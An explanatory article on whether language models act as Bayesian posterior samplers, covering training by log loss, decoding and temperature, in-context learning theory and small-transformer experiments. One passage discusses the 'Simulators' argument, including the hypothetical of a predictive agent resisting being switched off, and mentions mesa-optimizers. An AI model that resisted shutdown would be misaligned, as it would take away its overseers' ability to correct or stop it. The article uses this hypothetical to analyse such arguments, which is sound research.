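# Language models as Bayesian posterior samplers, and whether sampling can amount to choosing

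## What a language model outputs, and the argument that it only reports beliefs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models and build their answers one piece at a time, usually by picking each piece at random according to those probabilities. What the model computes can be described in terms of Bayesian statistics, which deals with revising beliefs in the light of evidence. On this description, the model infers from the text so far what kind of author or process is producing it, and the probabilities for the next piece express what it then expects. Some recent writing on AI argues further that if the program only forms expectations about text and then picks at random in proportion to them, it is reporting beliefs rather than choosing, and so it pursues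 nothing.

### From text to probabilities

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages can be split more finely. In a German example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) each become three tokens.

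Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which form the next-token distribution. For the context "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

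The network scores candidates for the next token. It could hardly score every possible sentence, since Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of twenty tokens. To produce a longer text, some procedure repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. A text produced this way is called a rollout.

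### How training sets the probabilities

In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon studied how well people can predict text, and people still use his method as a parlour game. One player hides a passage, and the other guesses it word by word from left to right. After a wrong guess, the first player gives the correct word, and the guesser continues from the true text. Jurafsky and Martin use the game to introduce how language models are trained, which closely resembles it.

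During training the network receives a passage that somebody else wrote and puts a probability on each next token. Its penalty at each position is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(the token that really came next)

The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

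Log loss is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the lowest average loss by stating the true frequencies. Suppose that in contexts of a certain kind the word "rain" comes next seven times in ten. A network that puts 0.7 on "rain" and 0.3 on everything else taken together has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). Putting 0.9 on "rain" raises the average to 0.76, because the loss is much larger in the three cases in ten where another word comes next. Putting 0.5 on it gives 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network towards the probabilities in the data, regardless of which word anyone would prefer to come next.

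The network also always continues from the true text, which is called teacher forcing. If it puts most of its probability on "snow" but the next word in the passage is "rain", the next context contains "rain". Nobody samples tokens from the network at this stage, so no token it rates as likely changes the text it receives next, or anything else.

That describes pretraining, and a network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers usually add two more stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. Instruction tuning applies the same log loss to instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses reinforcement learning (training on reward) or a similar method to make the continuation that people preferred in each pair more likely. The argument that a language model only reports beliefs applies most directly to base models.

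### The separate step that draws a token

After the network produces its probabilities, a second, much simpler program called the decoder picks a token. The simplest kind, a greedy decoder, always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same context gives the same text on every run if the weights and computing conditions stay fixed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to call language models inherently random.

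The usual alternative is to sample, that is, to pick each token with the probability the network gave it. A setting called temperature can reshape the probabilities beforehand. The decoder divides every raw score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that a low temperature exaggerates the lead of the front-runner and a high one shrinks it. In a worked example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support system has four candidate tokens for its next step in a refund dispute:

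| Candidate token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To draw from a column, the decoder lays the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token whose interval contains it. At T = 1, the interval for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637 and the interval for escalating the case runs from 0.637 to 0.839, so if the number is 0.7, the decoder picks escalating. At T = 0.5, the interval for looking up the order extends past 0.7, so with the same number the decoder picks looking up the order. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Restarting the generator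 from the same state under the same conditions gives the same draws.

Jurafsky and Martin report that greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling at T = 1 picks too many odd tokens, which are individually improbable but together common enough to spoil sentences. Most systems therefore sample at a lower temperature or exclude the least probable tokens, so their output departs somewhat from the network's own probabilities.

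Jurafsky and Martin use "language model" to mean the system that assigns the probabilities, whereas *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. The difference matters when someone asks whether "the model" chooses its words, because the network needs a decoder to pick a token.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The word "belief" comes from Bayes' rule. In an invented example, a reader has a page from a diary and knows that it belongs to either a gardener or a sailor, but not which. Statisticians call the diarist's identity a latent variable, meaning an unobserved fact that shapes the text. More generally, a text's latent generating process is its unobserved source, which may be an author, a topic, a task or a rule.

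Before reading anything, the reader thinks a gardener four times as likely as a sailor, say because more gardeners keep diaries. These starting probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are the prior. The first word on the page turns out to be "wind". Suppose a gardener's diary would have that word there with probability 0.1 and a sailor's with probability 0.4. These two figures, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

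P(source | text) = P(text | source) × P(source) / P(text)

For the gardener the product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and for the sailor it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. After this one word, the revised probabilities, called the posterior, are 0.5 each.

A prediction of the next word follows by averaging over what the reader still does not know. If "harbour" would come next with probability 0.02 in the gardener's diary and 0.30 in the sailor's, the reader should give it 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16. The general form is

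P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | source, text) × P(source | text)

where the sum runs over all possible sources. This is the posterior predictive distribution. A system whose outputs are random draws from a distribution computed from its posterior is a posterior sampler. In the diary case, drawing the next word from the averaged probabilities comes to the same thing as tossing a fair coin between gardener and sailor and then letting the winner write the word.

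If the system draws "harbour" and the decoder appends it to the text, Bayes' rule, applied to the longer text as if the diarist had written all of it, now gives the sailor a probability of 0.15 / 0.16, or about 0.94. The draw adds no information about who wrote the diary, but it largely determines that the rest of the page will read like a sailor's.

Engineers do not write a list of authors and weights into a language model, and the network outputs only the final figure, 0.16. According to the Bayesian account, the network's outputs are roughly what the calculation would give. The account does not describe how the network produces them.

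### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument can be stated compactly.

1. A network that has learned to predict text approximates the posterior predictive distribution for the text in front of it.
2. That distribution is a statement of belief about what comes next.
3. Drawing a token from the distribution adds chance and nothing else.
4. To choose is to select an output for its effects.

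Therefore the system, network and decoder together, does not choose its outputs, and it pursues nothing.

This argument is a reconstruction. Three writers hold versions of it that differ in which premises they rely on and how far they take the conclusion.

The best known version is Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that appeared shortly before ChatGPT. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that earlier theorists had sorted imagined AIs into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argues that GPT is none of these, using the name of OpenAI's family of language models for the whole type. *Simulators* describes GPT's training objective as Bayes-optimal inference, and text generation as "iteratively sampling from its posterior" and updating the prompt.

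According to janus, the network has no goals of its own because it is trained by teacher forcing. Training never samples the network's output or scores the effects of that output, so janus does not expect the network to care about the consequences of its text. An agent that cared about accurate prediction ought to want easier text to predict and to resist being switched off, and janus sees nothing in the training that would reward either. The essay also argues that under log loss an unsure network does best to spread its probability, while an agent maximising some quantity has no such reason to behave more randomly when it is unsure. Both arguments assume that training has produced a network that does what the objective rewards, and they apply only to the network. Janus grants that the characters in a generated text can have goals.

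*FAQ*, porby's question-and-answer piece on "goal agnosticism", also treats language models as approximate Bayesian inference, but its conclusion is more guarded. A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. This leaves open what it will do under a particular prompt, and porby says such systems are not necessarily safe. The argument depends little on sampling. It rests on the network mapping inputs to outputs one step at a time, with nothing in that process giving it a reason to care how the outputs affect the world.

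*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, focuses instead on the draw itself: "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The argument would apply to any learned distribution, so it does not need the Bayesian premise. Keshet's test for choosing involves commitments an agent can own, whereas premise 4 concerns effects. The paper also reaches a different conclusion, that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that build and use them. A system could fail Keshet's test and still steer events towards some outcome quite reliably, so the paper offers no assurance about safety and does not claim to.

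The premises need different kinds of support. The claim that trained networks approximate the posterior predictive distribution is empirical. The right probabilities minimize log loss, but a network with limited size and training may not reach that minimum. When researchers generate the data themselves and know the exact Bayesian answer, they can measure how far the network's predictions are from it.

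Whether such a distribution counts as a belief is mostly a conceptual question. In the argument, calling the probabilities beliefs implies that they are what the system expects and not also a plan for bringing something about. The definition of choosing is also conceptual, so no experiment could refute it, though a critic might find it too narrow or too broad. Anyone who accepts the definition still faces the empirical question of whether a given network's outputs would change if their effects changed.

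The claim that the draw adds only chance is partly a description of what the decoder does, which is plain from its code. But the argument also assumes that the draw is the only place where a choice could have occurred, even though the network has done nearly all of the computing before the decoder generates its random number.

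## In-context learning as inference about what is producing the text

The argument's first premise is that a network that has learned to predict text approximates the posterior predictive distribution. The support for this is partly mathematical. If the training texts come from a mixture of sources, the predictions with the lowest possible log loss are those given by Bayes' rule, even though the training procedure isn't defined in terms of sources, priors or posteriors.

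### Why the lowest loss belongs to the Bayesian prediction

Suppose every training text arises in two steps. Chance first selects a source, such as an author or a rule, with probability P(source), and the source then produces a text. The network receives the text without any label for its source. In the whole collection, a text x occurs with probability

P(x) = Σ P(source) × P(x | source)

Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to x, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The log losses at those tokens add up to −log q(x), and their average over the collection splits into two parts:

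Σ P(x) × (−log q(x)) = Σ P(x) × (−log P(x)) + Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / q(x))

The first sum on the right measures how unpredictable the texts are, and no change to the network affects it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x) equals P(x) for every text. The best possible network therefore assigns each text a probability equal to its frequency in the mixture.

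Its next-token predictions follow by division. The probability of a token after a given text is the frequency of the text with that token added, divided by the frequency of the text alone. Written out over the sources, this is

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | source, text) × P(text | source) × P(source) / P(text)

By Bayes' rule, the last three factors together equal P(source | text), so

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | source, text) × P(source | text)

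which is the posterior predictive distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave this derivation for any system that learns to predict sequences from many sources. They point out that the training data have already done the Bayesian filtering, which a small example makes visible.

### Alternation or a fair coin

In a simple example, texts contain only the symbols 0 and 1. Half come from a source that picks its first symbol at random and then strictly alternates, and the other half come from flips of a fair coin. A new text begins 0101.

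The alternating source produces this beginning with probability 1/2, because only its first symbol is random, and the coin produces it with probability 1/16. The priors are equal, so the posterior probability of the alternating source is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/16) = 8/9. The next symbol is certain to alternate if it comes from that source and has a 1/2 chance of alternating if it comes from the coin, so the overall probability that it alternates is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

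| Symbols so far, all alternating | Probability of the alternating source | Probability that the next symbol alternates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| 5 | 16/17 | 33/34 |

One repeated symbol rules out the alternating source, and from then on the prediction is 1/2.

A network could reach the same figure by counting. Among 3,200 training texts, about 800 from the alternating source and about 100 from the coin begin with 0101. Of these 900 texts, about 850 continue with 0, and 850/900 is 17/18. A network that matches the frequencies in its data gives the Bayesian answer even if it does nothing like the calculation above.

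The table also shows how fast such a predictor adapts. For a text from the alternating source, its total loss exceeds that of a predictor given the source in advance by at most log 2, about 0.69, however long the text is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the general bound as log(1 / prior probability of the source). Nearly all of the extra loss occurs in the first few symbols.

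A predictor that is right on average can still be overconfident about a particular text. One coin text in eight alternates for its first four symbols by luck, and the ideal predictor then gives a probability of 17/18 that the next symbol will continue the pattern, although the true chance is 1/2. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, studies a similar model in which the source can also switch partway through, and finds the same overconfidence in a perfect predictor. Raising the sampling temperature adds no information about which source is producing the text.

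### What the derivation assumes

The derivation describes the best possible network. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) state that to match it, a trained network must be able to represent the optimal predictor and its training must fully converge. They warn that limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation may keep real models from behaving as Bayesian predictors.

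*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that on a finite set of texts, the predictor with the lowest loss is one that reproduces the frequencies in that set. Most long passages occur only once, so this predictor would memorise them, giving the one recorded continuation of each a probability of 1. For Bayesian predictions about new text, training needs either unlimited fresh data or some feature of the network that makes it generalise instead of memorising.

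The result also covers only contexts that occur in training. The average loss weights every text by its frequency, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing, and two networks with perfect scores could treat it quite differently. Genewein and colleagues expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The derivation supports this for ordinary text, but many of the prompts people write are unusual.

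### Prompts made of examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a user enters "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on successive lines, the model gives "Polish" the highest probability. Xie, Liang and colleagues used this example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), where they asked why training on ordinary documents should produce this ability.

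In Xie and colleagues' model, documents are coherent because a single latent concept governs each one. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token at each. In short biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict a later sentence well, a language model must infer the concept from the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues propose that it infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way.

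But a list of examples is unlike an ordinary document. In biographies, a person's occupation follows their nationality, whereas the prompt goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is very improbable under the training distribution. The standard theorems about posteriors converging on the truth typically assume either that the evidence comes from the distribution the predictor has learned or that the observations are independent. The prompt meets neither condition under the training distribution.

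Xie and colleagues therefore compare the evidence inside the examples with the damage at the joins. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and θ any rival. In each example of k tokens, the tokens favour θ* over θ by an average amount that a KL divergence measures at each position. The joins can favour the rival, but only by a bounded amount per example. The concept θ* is distinguishable if, for every rival θ,

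KL₁(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KLₖ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where the two ε terms bound the misleading effect of starting an example afresh and of the separator between examples (a line break, say). If the examples supply 3 units of evidence against a rival on average and the joins cost at most 2, to take invented figures, each example leaves a net gain of at least 1. After ten examples the rival's weight relative to θ* has shrunk by a factor of about e^10, or 22,000.

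The theorem states that if the condition holds, then as the number of examples grows, the training distribution's most probable answer after the prompt becomes the most probable answer for the task. When some other concepts are too similar to θ* to distinguish from it, their predictions are similar too, and under further assumptions the bound on the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example. Longer examples therefore help even if the model never identifies a single concept.

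The proof assumes a model that fits the training distribution exactly, a prompt concept that occurs in training, and separators that are not much more likely under one concept than another. The theorem concerns only the most probable answer, so it does not show that sampled answers have the right frequencies.

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC. It has 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in all, which five equally likely concepts generate. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal memory. They then tested prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of 10 tokens,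 the percentages of correct answers were:

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

Changing the training data tested the explanation more directly. When all documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the training data contained every possible transition at random, so seeing many kinds of transition was not enough. It failed again on prompts from five concepts absent from training. All three failures fit the view that the network uses examples to select among the concepts in its training data.

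It is less clear how closely the networks match exact Bayesian prediction. With the 50-token vocabulary, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on held-out documents than the 12-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33), yet it answered far more prompts correctly. Average loss on documents evidently does not determine how well a network handles prompts unlike them. Reordering the same four examples also changed the four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The order might somewhat affect even an exact predictor trained on these documents, because the joins between examples give it information, so accuracy alone cannot show how much of the variation is error. Measuring that requires comparing a network's probabilities with a known posterior, as later experiments on small transformers did.

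Xie and colleagues found that giving no examples worked better than giving a few in some settings with twelve concepts, a 100-token vocabulary and more predictable transitions between states. Accuracy fell with the first examples but could recover with more. OpenAI's GPT-3 shows the same pattern on some language tests, including LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Xie and colleagues suspect that the model does worse at first because the prompt's format is unfamiliar. In the theory, the joins between examples mislead the model from the start, while the evidence in the examples builds up gradually.

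Later researchers have kept the basic equation, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on it to model in-context learning.

### De Finetti's theorem

Xie and colleagues built the latent concepts into their data. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti instead derives a latent variable from the predictions.

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences, meaning those whose joint probability stays the same when the observations are reordered. If a predictor treats an endless sequence as exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if a latent variable θ had been drawn from some prior and every observation had then been drawn independently from the distribution that θ fixes. Its predictions therefore have the posterior predictive form.

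Consider a program that predicts coin flips by a rule known as Laplace's:

P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

The program stores only the counts of heads and tails. It gives heads, heads, tails the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and it gives tails, heads, heads 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Reordering a sequence never changes its probability, so de Finetti's theorem applies. The latent variable is the coin's bias, and the prior makes all biases equally likely. The program contains neither a bias nor a prior, but its predictions exactly match those of a Bayesian who reasons about both.

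After two heads and one tail, the program gives heads a probability of 3/5. In a long rollout from that point, the share of heads settles at a value that differs from rollout to rollout, and across rollouts these values follow the posterior over the coin's bias. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) builds on this fact. For an exchangeable model, generating a long continuation is equivalent to drawing one value of the latent variable from the posterior and simulating data from it. The early random draws shift the later probabilities until they settle near one bias, without the program selecting a coin in advance.

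Language is not exchangeable word by word, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are not equally likely. The alternating-or-coin mixture is not exchangeable either, because it gives 0101 a probability of 9/32 and 0011 a probability of 1/32. The optimal predictor for this mixture is still Bayesian, since the log-loss derivation only requires the data to come from a mixture. De Finetti's theorem requires no assumption about where the data came from, but it does require exchangeable predictions. Ye and Namkoong apply it to larger units whose order should not matter, such as documents or question-and-answer pairs. A transformer's predictions may still depend on the order of these units, because it normally receives information about position and nothing forces it to ignore that information. Researchers have since used a related requirement, the martingale property, to test whether large language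 models update as Bayesians.

### Behaving like a Bayesian and computing a posterior

Laplace's rule shows that a system can behave exactly like a Bayesian without representing any hypotheses. Ortega and colleagues write that trained predictors behave *as if* they had a probabilistic model. They add that such a system must keep track of whatever in the past matters for prediction. The coin program does this by keeping two counts, and it never computes a posterior, although one could be computed from them.

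For a similar reason, matching predictions cannot show which latent variable a network uses. The alternating-or-coin predictor can also be described as a single process with no hidden source, which continues the alternation with probability 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10 and so on, and flips a fair coin for ever after the first repeat. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, so they have the same log loss, and training on that loss cannot favour either.

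To learn more, researchers have to look inside the network. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Deep de Finetti* by studying how a network represents a document's topics, which depend little on word order. They generated 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words, each mixing five topics in its own proportions, and trained a small transformer to predict the words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate the topic proportions from the network's internal activity. The probe identified a document's main topic 83% of the time when one topic tended to dominate and 71% when the topics were more evenly mixed, compared with 87% and 80% for a standard statistical topic model. Probes also recovered topic information from GPT-2 and Llama 2, two language models trained on natural text.

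These results show that the network's activity contains much of the information in the posterior over topics, but not that the network uses this information to predict words. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple table of word vectors directly on the topic task, and it did better than the probe, at 86% and 79%, so the information is not hard to extract from the words. In one control, probes on a transformer trained with one set of topics worked poorly on documents made from another set, which does point to learning in the network. To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter would have to change the internal estimate and check that the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

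Evidence about the model's behaviour is enough to support the first premise of the argument, but a claim that the network contains only beliefs would also require evidence about its mechanism.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

One rival account does specify a mechanism. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose that a transformer runs a small learning algorithm, gradient descent, on the examples while it processes the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, starts from a guess, measures the error on the data and shifts the guess slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

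Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3, and the learner fits a rule of the form y = wx, starting with w = 0. It multiplies each pair's error by x and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.1, this moves w to 1. The next two steps move w to 1.5 and then 1.75. The prediction for the input 3 is 3 after the first step, and it approaches 6 as w approaches 2.

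A transformer can do this in its attention layers, which let each position in the text collect information from other positions. The first step above amounts to adding up the outputs y, each multiplied by its own x and by the new input. A simplified attention layer computes the same kind of sum, collecting the outputs and weighting them by the products of the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make one layer perform exactly one gradient step. When they trained such layers on random linear tasks, the layers learned equivalent weights. Networks with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the error surface.

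They call these networks mesa-optimizers, a term for trained networks that run an optimisation process of their own. Here, the process reduces the error on the examples in the prompt and has no bearing on events outside the text.

The gradient-descent account is compatible with the Bayesian one when gradient descent approximates the Bayesian answer. Suppose the noise in the data and the prior on w both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that large values of w are improbable in advance. The posterior mean for w in the example is then 10 / (5 + 1), or about 1.67, which is also the ridge regression estimate. Gradient steps that include a pull towards zero give 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, and approach 1.67. A network with few layers can take only a few such steps. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that on random linear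 tasks a single simplified attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss by taking one step. So training can push a network towards the posterior mean, but the network's size limits how close it gets.

Experiments on linear tasks are consistent with this view. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers shift between known estimation methods as depth and noise vary, and that large, deep transformers converge on Bayesian estimators, according to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) describe the two lines of research as complementary.

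The evidence that language models trained on ordinary text learn in context by gradient descent is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues report several objections. Deutch and colleagues found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and faulted the measures behind an earlier claim that GPT models work this way. Shen and colleagues observed that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of examples, and that the hand-built weights in the theory do not resemble those of real models. Fu and colleagues argue that even on linear tasks transformers use something closer to Newton's method, which converges much faster. The Bayesian description of the predictions would still hold in that case, since Newton's method can approach the same answer.

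The accounts differ on tasks that are new to the model. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a function from zero, whereas gradient descent can fit examples of a function that never occurred in training. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) call selecting a function already seen in training "skill recognition" and learning a new one "skill learning". The GINC networks, which failed on new concepts, showed only recognition. But success on a new linear function would not refute the Bayesian account, because ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a prior that covers all linear functions. An experimenter has to check which prior a network's predictions fit, and whether that prior generated the training data.

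## How exactly small transformers compute known posteriors

Researchers measure how closely networks match the Bayesian answer by training them on artificial data from sources whose posterior is simple enough to calculate.

Statisticians often work with models whose posteriors are slow to compute, such as Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that transformers can approximate Bayesian predictions faster. The researchers chose a prior, generated artificial datasets from it and trained a transformer to predict missing values in them. Given a new dataset, the trained network outputs approximate posterior predictive probabilities in a single pass. This is orders of magnitude faster than standard methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possible values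 of the latent variables in a long random walk. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, extended the idea to sampling from the posterior over the latent variables themselves. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC.

### Two tasks with a known answer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) investigated whether a transformer can compute a posterior exactly. They built artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has a posterior that can be calculated exactly and far too many possible cases to memorise.

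One task uses a hidden bijection, which pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The sequence reveals the pairs one at a time, and the network predicts the output for each new input. Outputs that have already appeared are impossible and the rest are equally likely, so after 16 pairs each of the four remaining outputs has a probability of 1/4. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such bijections, and training uses at most about ten million, with a new one for every sequence, so the bijections in the test almost certainly did not appear in training.

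Another task uses a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five visible symbols. Each sequence starts with a header that gives its own probabilities for moving between states and for producing symbols. The correct belief about the current state then follows from a two-step update. Suppose there are two states, A and B, the belief in A is 0.9, and the state switches with probability 0.2 at each step. Before the next symbol appears, the probability of A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If that symbol has a probability of 0.1 in state A and 0.6 in state B, the belief in A falls to (0.74 × 0.1) / (0.74 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.6) = 0.074 / 0.230, or about 0.32.

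Both tasks test whether training produces a network that carries out the right calculation on cases it has never seen. They require little discovery, because the simple rule of spreading the probability evenly over unused outputs solves the first task exactly, and the header in the second gives the network the model it should use.

### How close the networks come

Agarwal and colleagues compare the entropy of the network's prediction with the entropy of the correct prediction. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. For transformers with about 2.7 million weights, the average error was 0.003 bits on the codes and 0.000075 bits on the hidden states, which the paper's abstract rounds to a range of 0.001 to 0.0001. The hidden-state network had trained on sequences of 20 steps. On sequences of 50 steps,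 its error rose smoothly to 0.029 bits, which suggests it had learned an update it could keep repeating.

These figures are impressive, but "exact" is too strong a word for them. A prediction can have the right spread and still favour the wrong symbols, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. On average, the network misplaced 2.7% of the probability for new code symbols and 1.8% for the hidden-state task. The 1.8% is hard to reconcile with the KL divergence they report for the same task, 0.00011. By Pinsker's inequality, that divergence allows an average of at most about 0.7%, so either one figure is wrong or the two averages cover different predictions. Precision also varied a lot between networks. A second transformer of nearly the same size, trained to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times the first network's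 error.

The comparison covers three other kinds of network. Mamba, a recent design, updates an internal memory, and the input determines what it keeps. An LSTM updates its memory less flexibly. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the whole context as one block of numbers and has neither attention nor memory. A third task tests whether a network can look up an earlier item by its content, by having it recall which target went with a given cue.

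| Network | Secret codes, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The MLP had as many weights as the transformer to within 1%, so size does not explain its failure. But attention is not essential for Bayesian prediction, since Mamba did better than the transformer on hidden states and the LSTM did nearly as well on the codes. The LSTM failed on hidden states, although LSTMs beat transformers on documents from hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Those documents came from five fixed concepts, which a network could store in its weights, whereas here the probabilities change with every sequence and the network has to look them up. Agarwal and colleagues accept that other training settings might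 narrow the gaps.

On a regression task, where the latent variables are continuous, the transformer was less precise. Its KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.034, against 0.22 for an MLP.

### What the transformer does inside

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages. The first layer gives the input symbols nearly perpendicular internal directions, which lets later layers look each one up separately. In the middle layers, attention narrows to the possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out. The last layers barely change where attention goes and mainly adjust the prediction's confidence. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others.

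The removals show that the network needs these parts, but not that the parts hold a posterior. Some of the evidence that they do comes from the code task, where the outputs of the attention layers lie along a curve in order of the correct entropy. But the correct entropy for a new symbol depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a network that only counted pairs could produce the same curve. Mamba's activity on the hidden-state task is stronger evidence because it falls into five clusters, one for each state that could be the most probable, and a count of the symbols seen could not produce those clusters.

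### Weighing one kind of rule against another

In both tasks the network always faces the same kind of source. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the kind of source uncertain as well. In the basic version, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 15. Half the sequences come from an arbitrary code and half from a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number and wraps round after 15.

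Suppose the first pair is 3 and 8. This fits a rotation by 5, but every first pair fits some rotation, so the probability of a rotation stays at 1/2. If the second pair is 7 and 12, its probability was 1 under the rotation by 5 and only 1/15 under an arbitrary code. The odds of a rotation rise to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.938. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability to 0.995. The more restrictive hypothesis gains because all its probability was on the pairs that followed, which is the Bayesian form of Occam's razor.

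A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to do this with an error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million got to 0.005. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence. For tasks that depend on the order of the numbers, a header gave the new order. The names of the symbols make no difference to the correct posterior, so an ideal Bayesian would do equally well. The small transformer's errors, in bits, were:

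| Rules to tell apart | Ordinary numbers | Symbols with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, or an arbitrary code | 0.12 | 1.28 |
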